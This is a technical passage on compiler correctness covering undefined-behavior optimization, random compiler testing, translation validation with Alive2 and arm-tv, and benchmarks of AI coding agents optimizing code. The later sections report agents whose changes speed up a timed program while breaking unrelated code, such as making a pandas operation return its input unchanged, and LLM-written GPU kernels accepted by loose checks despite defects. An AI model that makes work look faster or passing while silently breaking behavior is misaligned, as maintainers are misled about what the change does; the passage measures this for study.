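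In 2007 neither side had a good answer to whether such loops matter to whole programs, since a handful of small programs could support either view. felix-gcc timed arithmetic on very large numbers with and without `-fwrapv`, the option that makes signed overflow wrap. An addition took 84 processor cycles without the option and 82 with it, and a multiplication took 1,414 either way. A C++ test that Pinski had suggested, with bounds-checked arrays, was also very slightly faster with `-fwrapv`. Taylor replied that other people had measured a slowdown on the SPEC benchmarks.

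Lopes, who works on LLVM, at first thought the performance gains from exploiting undefined behavior were probably not negligible. When Popescu proposed studying the question, Lopes replied in *Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C* by pointing to a loop that ran 39% faster. Lopes also warned that the experiment would require changing the compiler itself, because compiler options alone would not be enough.

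The two then did this together. They identified 18 ways in which Clang and LLVM exploit undefined behavior and made sure each could be switched off, using 6 existing options and adding 12 new ones. They compiled 24 programs totaling 7.3 million lines of code and ran 129 performance tests on Intel, AMD and ARM processors. They treated differences below 2% as noise.

On average, switching off all 18 changed performance little. AMD and Intel processors lost less speed than ARM, probably because they can execute a few extra instructions with almost no slowdown. But with link-time optimization, the programs ran faster on ARM on average.

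Individual programs did lose speed. The researchers analyzed ten slowdowns in detail, including these:

| Program | What they switched off | Slowdown | Can the compiler recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| simdjson | Assuming that C++ objects are properly aligned in memory | 13% | Yes, with link-time optimization |
| pbzip2 | Deleting null tests, as in tun | 3.2% | Yes, with moderate work on LLVM |
| simdjson | Trusting conditions that the programmer promises will hold | 4% | No |
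| sqlite | Assuming that data has its usual alignment | 3% | No |

The unrecoverable loss in simdjson comes from an assumption the programmer states explicitly. The program checks a text once and then reads it again, and the programmer tells the compiler that the second reading can't fail. No standard compiler analysis could work that out. felix-gcc did not object to explicit assumptions of this kind, and in 2007 demanded that GCC also make its assumption about overflow opt-in.

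Speed differences of a few percent also call for caution. One program became 7% faster when the compiler added checks to its divisions, but only because the checks shifted a busy loop to a position in memory that the processor handles better.

A more important limit of the study is that some undefined behavior can't be switched off. A compiler can make division by zero harmless by testing the divisor first. It can't do the same with little overhead for a read or write through a pointer that points outside its array, because an ordinary pointer doesn't record where the array ends. Fat pointers do carry this information, but Popescu and Lopes considered their overhead far too high and left such accesses undefined. Their result therefore doesn't show that C could be made memory-safe with little overhead. They also acknowledge that they may have missed some uses of undefined behavior in the compiler.

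Fairly direct evidence shows, though, that most programs hardly slow down when the compiler stops exploiting null pointers and signed overflow, the two kinds of undefined behavior in the tun and GCC cases. The argument from speed is therefore much weaker than its defenders supposed in 2007, at least for whole programs on current processors.

### Choosing a dialect with compiler options

Programmers who want signed addition to wrap can compile with `-fwrapv`, which makes the check in `foo` work as its author intended. Pinski pointed this out repeatedly, adding that most commercial compilers made the same assumption without offering a way to turn it off. GCC also has `-ftrapv`, which is meant to stop the program when a signed operation overflows, though another participant in the thread replied that it didn't work.

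Asking the compiler for less optimization does not reliably preserve checks. Postgres did this, but Wang and colleagues found compilers that delete some checks even at the lowest level, `-O0`.

These options change the language the program is written in, but they appear only in its build settings. Someone who copies `foo` into another project copies the check without the option that makes it work. The kernel developer who nearly proposed dropping `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` could see the option but couldn't see why it was there.

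A sanitizer, by contrast, is a compiler feature that adds checks to a program and reports undefined operations as they happen. If a test calls `foo` with the largest `int`, the sanitizer reports the overflow and its line number, but it reports nothing if the only test calls `foo(100)`. Popescu and Lopes note that most such tools slow programs down too much for developers to leave them on in production. They also mention a tool that searches for optimizations that delete the sanitizers' own checks.

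### Why friendly C failed

In 2014 Regehr, Pascal Cuoq and Matthew Flatt proposed a dialect called friendly C, which would have set milder rules for many operations that C leaves undefined. For example, signed addition would wrap on overflow, and a shift by too many places would give an unspecified result instead of removing all guarantees about the program's behavior. Compilers could have offered the dialect as a single option.

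Regehr gave up on the idea the following year. Many people wanted a friendlier C, but they could not agree on what it should define.

This happens even with simple addition, as in the argument over bug 30475. felix-gcc wanted overflow to wrap because existing checks depended on it. But a program that continues with a wrapped number may go on to allocate too little memory, so someone else could reasonably want it to stop, as Swift programs do. For shifts, processors already produce different results, and a dialect would have to choose among them. Any rule a dialect adopts will make code slower on some machines or break programs that rely on another rule, and a few researchers had no authority to impose that on anyone.

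### What C++26 changes

A standards committee has the authority to restrict how compilers exploit undefined behavior, but it has done so one operation at a time. C++26 moves reading a variable that the program has never set into a new category called erroneous behavior. The variable now has some definite value, so the compiler can no longer assume that the read never happens. A programmer who wants the old rule for a particular variable, such as a large array that the program will fill later, can mark it `[[indeterminate]]`, which makes the exception visible in the source code.

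C++26 also limits time travel with Herring's observable checkpoints, which file output creates automatically. For other cases, such as a warning that the program only stores in memory, the programmer can add one by hand:

```cpp
void inc(int *p) {
    if (!p) bad("Null!\n");
    std::observable_checkpoint();
    ++*p;
}
```

The compiler must now carry out the call to `bad` before it can assume anything from the last line. The compiler generates no instructions for the checkpoint itself, so the checkpoint adds no run time. GCC's developers added the function in October 2025, according to the bug entry Jelinek (2025) opened to track the work. C23 has a similar rule and also treats every access to a volatile object as a checkpoint. The C++ committee considered treating volatile accesses the same way but did not reach consensus.

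A checkpoint would not have helped in either of the earlier cases, because in tun the undefined operation comes before the test, and in `foo` it is part of the test.

| Remedy | Null test in tun | Overflow check in `foo` | Warning in `inc` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` | protects it | no effect | protects it |
| `-fwrapv` | no effect | protects it | no effect |
| `std::observable_checkpoint` | no effect | no effect | protects it |

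### A plan for the rest

Dereferencing a null pointer and overflowing a signed integer remain undefined in C++26. The most ambitious attempt to change this is proposal P3100, *A framework for systematically addressing undefined behaviour in the C++ Standard* (Doumler and Berne, 2026). It lists 82 explicit cases of undefined behavior in the core language and sorts them into ten categories. The largest category, with 52 cases, covers using memory as the wrong type or at the wrong time, such as after an object's lifetime has ended. Arithmetic accounts for 10 cases.

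The list can't include operations that the standard fails to describe. These are also undefined, but nobody can be sure of having found them all. Doumler and Berne treat the omissions as wording errors to be corrected as people discover them.

The proposal adds implicit assertions for cases that a running program can detect. Before computing `a + 100`, for example, the program would assert that the sum fits into an `int`. C++26 already has assertions that programmers write themselves, and whoever builds the program chooses whether a failed assertion stops the program, produces a report or has no effect. P3100 would extend the same choice to the implicit assertions. Wherever possible, it also defines what happens if the program continues after a failure, so the compiler could no longer treat the failure as impossible. Programmers could opt out where speed matters to avoid the overhead.

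The proposal requires agreement on 82 separate pieces of wording and on what happens when a program continues after an overflow. Not everyone has to agree on whether the overflow should stop the program, the kind of question that ended the friendly C effort.

In 2025 the committee planned to publish the work in a separate document alongside C++26, but that stalled, and Doumler and Berne now aim for C++29. In March 2026 the group responsible for the language's evolution voted 58 to 3, with 5 neutral, to have them apply their rules to every case that a program can check at run time. The August 14, 2026 version contains the full wording, which the group has asked to review case by case.

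## Translation validation, or checking each rewrite

A compiler can break the rules of a language by mistake, however exact those rules are. Compiler writers have three main ways to gain confidence that it doesn't. They can prove the compiler correct, as CompCert's developers did for most of theirs. They can compile many test programs and look for wrong results. Or they can check each rewrite against its input after the compiler makes it, which is called translation validation.

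| Method | When the work happens | What a success covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Once, and again whenever a proved pass changes | Every program |
| Random testing | Before a release | The test programs, on the paths they took |
| Translation validation | After each rewrite | That rewrite |

### Testing compilers with random programs

A fixed test suite contains only programs that somebody thought of writing. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) instead used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. This method, a form of differential testing, doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its global variables. If one compiler's version prints a different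 checksum from the others, that compiler is probably wrong. The researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

The comparison is meaningful only if each program has a single correct result. If a program contained the earlier call `add(a(), b())`, it could print "ab" when built with one correct compiler and "ba" when built with another. The C99 standard describes 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, and a Csmith program must not depend on any of them. Csmith therefore puts arithmetic that might overflow inside functions that check for it, forces array indexes into range, and, while generating the program, tracks what each pointer may refer to. If a new piece of code is unsafe, Csmith discards it and tries another.

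Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. These counts include both compiler crashes and miscompilations. Developers fixed most of the GCC and LLVM bugs, and GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently miscompiled another. The version of GCC that came with one Ubuntu release got a comparison of two constants wrong, treating 1 as greater than 255 when 1 was a signed character and 255 an unsigned one. Of the GCC and LLVM bugs, 23 appeared even with optimization turned off (`-O0`).

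CompCert did much better, but Csmith found errors there too. Six were miscompilations by the front end, the part that first processes the C code, which had no proof at the time. One involved this function:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The value of `1 && x` is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 generated code that returned 0. Another error came from the mathematical definition of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number in a certain instruction. CompCert could then generate an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes, although the number has to fit into 16 bits. The assembler rejected it, so no wrong program resulted. The proof was correct, but it was about a processor slightly different from the real one. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the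 proof to more of the compiler, and the long search described earlier found no wrong code in the next version.

The researchers also ran a million random programs through versions of GCC and LLVM released over several years. LLVM 2.4 produced wrong code in 7.5% of the tests, and LLVM 2.8 in 0.0002%. Between those releases, LLVM's developers had fixed dozens of bugs that Csmith found, so the drop is weaker evidence about code that Csmith doesn't generate, such as code with floating-point numbers or strings. Each test also follows only one path through the compiled program. If a compiler mishandles a case that the program never reaches, the checksum is still correct.

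### Checking the result instead of the compiler

Hanan Samet wrote a dissertation in 1975 on automatically proving that optimized translations are correct. *Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) gave the technique its name and proposed that after every compiler run, a separate phase should verify the code just produced. Their validator handled a non-optimizing compiler from the language SIGNAL to C.

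Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the idea to GCC. The validator compares GCC's intermediate representation of the program before and after each pass, and required no changes to GCC. At 10,500 lines, it is about as long as a single GCC pass, because confirming that two versions of a program agree is easier than deciding which rewrites to make and where. The check does not depend on whether a compiler, a person or a language model wrote the new version.

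Necula counts two executions as equivalent if they make the same function calls, with the same arguments and the same contents of memory at each call, and return the same result. No algorithm can decide this equivalence for every pair of programs, so the validator must fail on some correct rewrites. How often it does so matters in practice.

### How a validator handles a loop

A compiler might replace the multiplication in this loop with a running addition, which is faster on many processors. Necula works through a similar example.

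```c
/* before */
for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
    a[i] = g * i + 3;

/* after */
unsigned v = 3;
for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    a[i] = v;
    v = v + g;
}
```

If `g` is 5, both versions store 3, 8, 13 and so on. To show that they agree for every `g` and every `n`, the validator looks for a simulation relation, like the ones in CompCert's proof, but it has to find the relation by itself:

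1. It matches points in the two programs. Here it pairs the start of an iteration in the old loop with the start of an iteration in the new one.
2. It guesses how the variables are related at those points. Both loops must store the same value in `a[i]`, which requires *v* = *g*·*i* + 3. The validator also assumes that `i`, `n`, `g` and the array agree.
3. It checks that the relation holds at the beginning. There *i* is 0 and *v* is 3, and *g*·0 + 3 is 3.
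4. It checks that one iteration preserves the relation. If *v* = *g*·*i* + 3, both versions store the same value. The new loop then sets *v* to *g*·*i* + 3 + *g*, which equals *g*·(*i* + 1) + 3, as the relation requires for the next value of *i*.
5. It checks that the loops end together. Both test `i < n`, and the relation guarantees that they test the same numbers.

By induction, the relation holds after any number of iterations. The equation in step 4 also holds when unsigned numbers wrap around, so very large values don't need a separate case.

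Suppose a faulty compiler puts `v = v + g` before the store. The new loop then stores *g*·*i* + 3 + *g*, so step 4 fails unless *g* is 0, although a test that used *g* = 0 would pass.

Steps 1 and 2 are the hard part, because the validator has only the two programs and no explanation of the compiler's changes. Necula first uses symbolic evaluation, which computes with names instead of numbers. A block of code that calculates 5 + *i*, then *i*·5, then their sum gives the expression (5 + *i*) + (*i*·5). If a pass reorders the calculations or renames the variables, the expression stays the same. The validator then goes through both programs together. At each branch, it uses rules of thumb to judge whether the compiler kept the branch, reversed it or removed it. It also collects equations that must hold, starting with those for results, and works backward to find what must have been true at the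 start of each block.

The loop also shows how a validator can inherit a compiler's assumptions. If `g` is a global variable in memory, the proof depends on writes to `a[i]` never changing `g`. GCC and Necula's validator both assume this because `a` and `g` are different objects. A program that writes past the end of `a` could still change `g`. C leaves such a write undefined, so the compiler may ignore that possibility, but the validator will not warn about it.

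Necula tested the validator while GCC compiled itself and the Linux kernel. On GCC's 5,909 functions, the validator failed to solve 0.01% of the equations for instruction scheduling and 0.1% for register allocation, but over 3% for loop optimizations and for the removal of repeated calculations. A person has to investigate each failure, which may be a false alarm, and some optimizations produced failures in about one function in ten. On a 100-line program that exposed a known bug in GCC's loop unrolling, the validator reported the bug and three false alarms. Checking a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself.

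### Alive2 step by step

Lopes and colleagues designed Alive2, their tool for LLVM, to avoid false alarms even if it misses some bugs, because compiler developers soon stop reading a tool's reports if many are wrong. Alive2 checks refinement because an equality test would reject many of LLVM's correct rewrites.

Given a function before and after a pass, Alive2 works as follows:

1. It unrolls each loop up to a fixed bound by writing out copies of the loop's body. With a bound of 3, it ignores executions that would need more iterations than the three copies can represent.
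2. It encodes both functions as logical formulas. Each variable gets a value and a separate flag for whether it is poison. The formulas also describe the contents of memory and whether the function has executed immediate undefined behavior.
3. It asks an SMT solver, called Z3, for an input on which the new function does something that the old one could not have done.
4. If the solver finds such an input, Alive2 reports it as a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the rewrite is correct within the bound. If the solver runs out of time or memory, Alive2 reaches no verdict.

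Alive2 splits the request in step 3 into smaller ones, roughly one for each part of the definition of refinement, so it can report to the user which part failed.

LLVM had long made a rewrite that shows why the poison flag matters. The instruction `select x, y, false` returns `y` if `x` is true, and false otherwise. LLVM replaced it with `and x, y`, which is true only if both are. For ordinary values of `x` and `y` there are four cases, and the two instructions agree in all of them. Their formulas differ only in the flag:

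| Version | Value | The result is poison if |
|---|---|---|
| `select x, y, false` | `y` if `x` is true, else false | `x` is poison, or `x` is true and `y` is poison |
| `and x, y` | true if both are true | `x` or `y` is poison |

The solver searches for a case in which the condition in the last row holds and the one above it doesn't. It finds *x* = false and *y* = poison. The old instruction ignores `y` and returns false, but the new one returns poison, so the rewrite is not a refinement. Most of the errors Alive2 found when it checked the compilation of five ordinary programs had this cause. Correcting the rewrite meant changing several other optimizations that relied on the `and`, as well as LLVM's machine code generator.

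Other bugs came from applying a permission too broadly. In one, LLVM deleted the addition of +0.0 to a product. The multiplication carried the `nsz` flag, which lets a zero result have either sign, but the addition did not. Adding +0.0 to −0.0 gives +0.0, so the original function could never return −0.0, but the rewritten one could.

### What the checks found in LLVM

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite, which contains about 36,000 functions that test rewrites of the IR. LLVM's developers run these tests constantly and seldom see one fail, but a typical test only checks whether the optimized code contains the text its author expected. If the author expected an incorrect rewrite, the test passes as long as LLVM keeps making it.

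Alive2 found 121 violations of refinement in the suite. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail when an outside tool ran them. Of the rest, 43 were rewrites that went wrong only if an input was `undef`, and 18 added a branch on `undef` or poison. The researchers reported 47 new bugs. By the time they published, 28 had been fixed, seven of them with the researchers' own patches. They did not report every violation, partly because developers already knew about some.

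The work also led to eight changes to LLVM's language reference, which defines the IR. The researchers wrote five and advised on the other three. These changes are as important as the bug fixes, because an alarm from Alive2 shows only that its definition of the IR differs from the one some LLVM pass relies on. Somebody still has to find out which definition is right, and the reference did not always contain the answer.

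One such case is an instruction that rearranges the elements of two vectors, which are short rows of numbers that the processor handles together. A list called the mask determines which element goes where. The researchers believed that when the mask contains `undef`, poison in the input vectors could spread to the result, and they reported optimizations that were wrong under this reading. LLVM's developers discussed it and decided that poison does not spread in this way, so the optimizations were correct and Alive2's definition had to change.

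The developers also had not yet decided whether a NaN's bit pattern must survive when a program reinterprets an integer's bits as a floating-point number and then turns them back into an integer. Many different bit patterns represent NaN, and processors differ in which ones they use. Some of LLVM's existing optimizations are incorrect if the pattern must survive, and others are incorrect if it may change. Alive2 had to adopt one of these rules to produce any formula at all, and its developers chose to let the pattern change.

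Defining LLVM's IR with formulas exposes cases that English prose can leave open for years without anyone noticing. Lopes and colleagues insisted only that LLVM follow a single definition of the IR, not necessarily theirs. LLVM's developers have since come to use Alive2 when they argue about rewrites, and by 2025 more than 900 issues in the project's bug tracker linked to the Alive2 website.

### What Alive2 cannot check

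The most obvious gap is that Alive2 checks loops only up to a bounded number of iterations, while the relation *v* = *g*·*i* + 3 covers any number. Some rewrites need a high bound. If a pass combines 32 iterations of a loop into one, Alive2 has to unroll the original at least 64 times to cover two iterations of the new loop. But raising the bound makes the formulas larger, so the solver runs out of time or memory on more functions.

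To see how many bugs Alive2 misses, the researchers picked 36 incorrect rewrites at random from other people's public bug reports. Alive2 detected 29. Of the seven it missed, one involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 doesn't support, and one appeared only after about 65,000 iterations. It missed the other five because it assumed that a called function never changes the caller's local variables, even if the caller has shared a pointer to them.

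On ordinary programs, missing verdicts were more common than missed bugs. The researchers compiled five programs, including gzip and the database SQLite, and checked about 24,400 pairs of functions in which LLVM had changed something:

| Outcome | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct within the bound | 5,364 | 22% |
| Violated refinement | 84 | 0.3% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
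| Used a feature that Alive2 did not support | 12,840 | 53% |

Raising the time limit for each solver call from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. The version of Alive2 described in 2021 did not support function pointers or volatile variables, among other features, so it could not have checked `read_pair`, the function that reads two bytes from a device.

Alive2 also compares one function at a time, so it can't check a pass that uses facts about one function to rewrite another. A proof about 32-bit numbers doesn't carry over to 64-bit numbers either, because each formula fixes the width of its variables. Liao and colleagues attribute the limits on loops, number widths and scale to the bounded, solver-based design, so further engineering can ease but not remove them.

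### Following the program down to machine code

Alive2 checks only LLVM's IR, but LLVM's backend, which turns IR into machine code, performs many optimizations of its own. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) extends the checks to machine code for 64-bit ARM processors, which most phones use. Its tool, arm-tv, translates the backend's machine code for a function back into IR and simplifies it with LLVM's own optimizer. A modified Alive2 then checks whether the result refines the original function.

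One of the bugs they found involved replacing a single element in a vector of 16 bytes. LLVM's IR defines the result as poison if the position is outside the range from 0 to 15. The backend turned the operation into an instruction that stores one byte at the vector's address plus the position. This is correct for positions within the range, but position 1,000 overwrites a byte outside the vector, which an attacker who controls the position might be able to exploit. This is a bug because poison permits only a useless vector, not damage elsewhere in memory. LLVM now keeps only the last four bits of the position, so position 1,000 replaces element 8.

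Differential testing could easily miss this bug, because a test would have to use a position outside the range, and somebody would have to notice the damage and trace it to the compiler. The researchers also found the same mistake in the instruction that reads an element, where it would be even harder to notice because a stray read changes nothing in memory.

They reported 45 miscompilations between April 2022 and July 2025, of which LLVM's developers have fixed 39. They found most of them by combining arm-tv with random testing. One tool generated or altered programs to produce unusual code, and arm-tv checked LLVM's compilation of that code along every path. arm-tv found no miscompilations in SPEC CPU 2017, a collection of realistic programs, though it often reached no verdict there. With ten minutes of processor time per function, it timed out on 3.1% of the functions from LLVM's test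 suite and 40% of those from SPEC, which are larger and use pointers heavily.

Like Alive2, arm-tv ran into rules that nobody had settled. A Boolean argument has one bit, but a caller passes it in a much larger register and has to fill the other bits. ARM's rules require zeros in the next seven bits, while an LLVM annotation can require sign extension, which copies the single bit into all the others. Nobody had documented which rule took precedence. One mode of LLVM's backend copied the bit up to 32 bits, while another filled in the seven zeros first, as arm-tv did. The developers chose copying the bit, so the second mode and arm-tv both had to change.

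### Giving each loop its own bound

A more recent project tries to get more out of bounded checking. Jelvani, Martin and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Exploring Locally Bounded Translation Validation*, start from a faulty edit like this one:

```c
for (int k = 0; k < m; k++)
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (i < 2)                 /* added by the edit */
            a[i] += b[i] * c[i];
```

The two versions agree until the inner loop's third iteration, where *i* is 2, so Alive2 finds no difference with a bound of 2. With a bound of 3 on both loops it would find one, but unrolling them produces 3 × 3 = 9 copies of the body. The error doesn't depend on the outer loop, so a bound of 1 there and 3 on the inner loop is enough and needs only three copies.

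Nobody knows in advance which combination of bounds will reveal an error, so the researchers' program picks one at random and runs Alive2. If Alive2 proves refinement with bounds of 3 and 2, for example, the program skips every combination with equal or smaller bounds, because the proof covers those too. After a timeout, it skips all combinations with equal or larger bounds, which would probably time out as well. If Alive2 finds a counterexample, the search ends. With these rules, the program usually had to try no more than about 10% of the combinations.

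For one function with three nested loops, Alive2 could handle a shared bound of at most 10 in the time allowed. When each loop had its own bound, it could also verify the combinations (15, 15, 6) and (15, 2, 15). A shared bound of 15 would have required 3,375 copies of the innermost loop body.

In TSVC, a collection of small loops for testing compilers, 22 functions benefited, some with more than twice as many verified combinations as before. In larger programs, only 4 of 86 eligible functions benefited in the audio encoder oggenc and 5 of 56 in SQLite. bzip2 and gzip showed no improvement, mostly because Alive2 timed out regardless of the bounds. These gains are in the number of combinations of bounds that Alive2 could verify, not in compiler errors found, and even the best combination does not cover a sixteenth iteration.

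### What must still be trusted

A validator removes the need to trust the pass it checks, but users have to trust the validator instead. For Alive2, that means trusting about 23,000 lines of C++, as well as Z3 and the LLVM code that reads IR files. While building Alive2, its developers found six bugs in Z3 that could make it give wrong answers. All but one of the Z3 bugs they came across, including crashes, have since been fixed.

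arm-tv requires more trust, because it needs a correct account of what each ARM instruction does. Berger and colleagues wrote one by hand for about 1,400 instructions, based on ARM's 4,000-page manual, and discovered numerous mistakes when they tested it. They also derived a second one automatically from a machine-readable description that ARM publishes, and this was almost entirely correct from the start. arm-tv depends on LLVM's optimizer as well, to simplify the code that it has translated back into IR. A few of its alarms turned out to come from errors in that optimizer and not in the backend.

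The researchers worry most about properties they forgot to check. Compiled functions must follow many conventions to work together, such as restoring certain registers before they return. The arm-tv tool checks as many of these conventions as its developers could identify, but they are not sure they found them all.

The definition of refinement has the same problem. A validator that uses LLVM's definition would prove that deleting the `memset` call from `hash_password` is correct, even though this leaves the password in memory.

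## What coding agents break when they optimize

Alive2 can check an LLVM rewrite against a written definition of refinement. A coding agent usually has only the project's tests, and the maintainer who reviews its change often has little more. Those tests catch some of what agents break. Researchers find other damage only by applying stricter checks, which are sometimes wrong too.

### Changes that fail the project's tests

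*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) collects 498 optimization tasks from nine Python projects, including the numerical library NumPy and the data-table library pandas. Each task comes from a pull request in which a human expert made the project faster without changing its tests. The agent gets the code from before that change and a short program that runs slowly, and has to make the program faster. The researchers then run the existing tests that cover the code the expert edited, about 54,000 per task on average.

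They gave each of 15 models, all from 2025, one attempt at every task:

| Model | Changes that failed tests | Changes that passed and beat the expert's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 9% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 47% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 15% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 46% |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | 18% | 25% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 19% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19% | 18% |
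| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 37% |
| Kimi K2-0905 | 26% | 19% |
| GLM-4.6 | 33% | 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45% | 13% |

Newer models did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke tests in 40% of its changes, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 14%. But even the model with the lowest rate in the table broke the project's own tests in about one task in eleven.

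Some changes sped up the program being timed but broke unrelated code. The pandas operation `groupby.apply` splits a table into groups and runs a function on each. One agent made it return the table unchanged. Another agent replaced NumPy's `arange`, which generates sequences of numbers, for the whole module.

Agents also tended to add caches and shortcuts for special cases, whereas the experts reduced the work done for each item. In one pandas task, the expert avoided converting data to a slow general-purpose format and made the program 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for data with no missing values, which made the program 2.3 times faster. Such a shortcut is a rewrite with a precondition, like replacing `x / 2` with `x >> 1`, so the agent has to identify the right condition and make the code check for it.

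Low-level code adds the risk of crashes. *GSO*, by Shetty, Jain and colleagues, presents a benchmark of 102 optimization tasks from 10 codebases. It describes an agent that tried to shrink images faster by processing eight pixels at once. The agent's code accessed memory unsafely at the edges of the image, and the program crashed.

Agents can repair many such errors when shown the failing tests. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1 revise its changes to GSO's projects up to five times. After each attempt, the system rebuilt the project, ran the tests affected by the change and returned any failures to the model. In the first round, 53 of the 102 tasks had a build error or a failed test, but by the fifth only 5 did. This feedback can't correct behavior that no test covers, and Qi and colleagues found plenty of untested behavior in merged changes.

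### How reliable the benchmarks are

Running time depends on the machine, so a benchmark's results may not hold elsewhere. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) retimed the experts' changes from three benchmarks on four types of Google Cloud machine, three times on each. They checked whether each change still met its benchmark's original standard for a real speedup. In SWE-fficiency, 411 of 498 changes met it every time, compared with 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. The typical SWE-Perf change had reduced running time by just 0.03%, so a little noise was enough to hide it.

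Rankings are fragile too. GSO and SWE-fficiency shared eight public submissions, and their leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 possible pairs in opposite order. Under SWE-fficiency's scoring rule, the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in a submission's score.

These problems mostly affect the speed measurements. All 498 SWE-fficiency tasks ran successfully in every replay, so the shares of changes that failed tests are probably more dependable than the ranking of models by speed. Impossible tasks don't explain the failures either, because at least one of ten public submissions passed the tests on each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that remained after the replay. On 449 of those tasks, at least one submission also ran faster than the original program.

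### Newer agents and hidden checks

*FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 60 tasks in seven programming languages. Six models attempted each task three times, for 1,080 runs. Half the tasks asked for a faster version in the same language, and half for a rewrite in another language, such as Rust or Go.

The agents never saw the checks. Each check runs the old and new programs on the same input and compares their return values, errors, printed output and exit codes. This is differential testing with the old code as the reference. A single difference fails the whole submission.

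| Model | Runs that failed the behavior checks |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.8% |

These rates are higher than the best ones on SWE-fficiency, but the tasks are different and many are harder. When agents kept the code in the same language, 86.5% of their submissions passed. When they translated it into another language, 65.0% passed for single modules and 32.6% for whole packages. A translation has to reproduce everything the old language did automatically. For example, Python's integers can grow without limit, while Rust's ordinary integers have a fixed size.

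The failures are often small. In a Python package that handles network addresses, an agent replaced some of the arithmetic with operations on bits. The new code was faster and passed 1,564 of 1,567 assertions, but it broke a few obscure rules about subnet masks, which determine which part of an address identifies the network. A reviewer could easily approve such a change, and only a program that uses one of the affected masks would go wrong.

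Agents fail even more often by producing a correct program that is not measurably faster. This happened in 445 of the 1,080 runs, and in 208 of these the new program was slower. One C++ image parser ran at about a thirtieth of its original speed. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization (2026)* reports a similar pattern for whole software systems. Of 982 attempts that earned no score, 48.7% were correct but did not improve performance.

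### The kernel that turned NaN into zero

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs many calculations in parallel on a graphics processor. Kernels do most of the arithmetic in modern machine learning, so developers want them to run faster, and many research groups now have language models write them. The reference program for a kernel is usually a module from the machine-learning library PyTorch that performs the same calculation.

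The usual test is quite loose. It runs the new kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed size and accepts the result *x* if it is close to the reference result *y*, meaning that

|*x* − *y*| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |*y*|.

If the right answer is 5, anything from 4.94 to 5.06 passes. Some tolerance is necessary, because a fast kernel adds numbers in a different order and so rounds differently. But a tolerance only helps to compare ordinary numbers, and the random inputs are all ordinary numbers.

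One very common operation, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. It is easy to write in two ways:

```c
float relu_a(float x) { return x < 0 ? 0 : x; }
float relu_b(float x) { return x > 0 ? x : 0; }
```

`relu_a` and `relu_b` return equal results for every ordinary number. For example, both return 0 for −3 and 3 for 3. But if `x` is NaN ("not a number"), both `x < 0` and `x > 0` are false, so `relu_a` returns NaN and `relu_b` returns 0.

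PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN when given NaN, as `relu_a` does. If an agent replaces it with `relu_b`, a NaN caused by an earlier error becomes an ordinary zero. A compiler may replace `relu_a` with `relu_b` only if the programmer has set both `nnan`, which means NaN will never occur, and `nsz`, which means the sign of a zero doesn't matter. It needs `nsz` because the two functions return zeros with different signs for −0.

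### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

This kind of defect is common. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, audited a public collection of kernels that language models had written to replace PyTorch modules. They kept kernels with a recorded speedup, which they took as a sign that the collection's own system had accepted them. They then excluded cases that their tools could not test fairly, which left 2,638.

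Their verifier has twelve checks based on the Kernel Contracts taxonomy, an existing list of properties. Ten of the checks applied to these kernels. Several checks need no numerical tolerance. One puts NaN and infinity at known positions in the input and requires the output to have them in the same places as the reference output. Another runs the kernel five times and requires identical results.

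Of the 2,638 kernels, 1,639 (62.1%) violated at least one requirement, and 1,043 (39.5%) failed in a way that no tolerance could excuse:

| Failure | Kernels |
|---|---|
| NaN or infinity does not appear where the reference has it | 868 |
| Results differ between identical runs | 126 |
| The kernel fails to run | 62 |
| Results share memory that another call may overwrite | 25 |
| The GPU reports an error during the checks | 16 |

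Some kernels appear in more than one row.

Suppose a program multiplies two pairs of matrices and keeps both results. If the kernel returns the same block of memory each time, the second multiplication overwrites the first result. A test that checks each result immediately will miss the error. One accepted kernel with this defect had a recorded speedup of 4.04.

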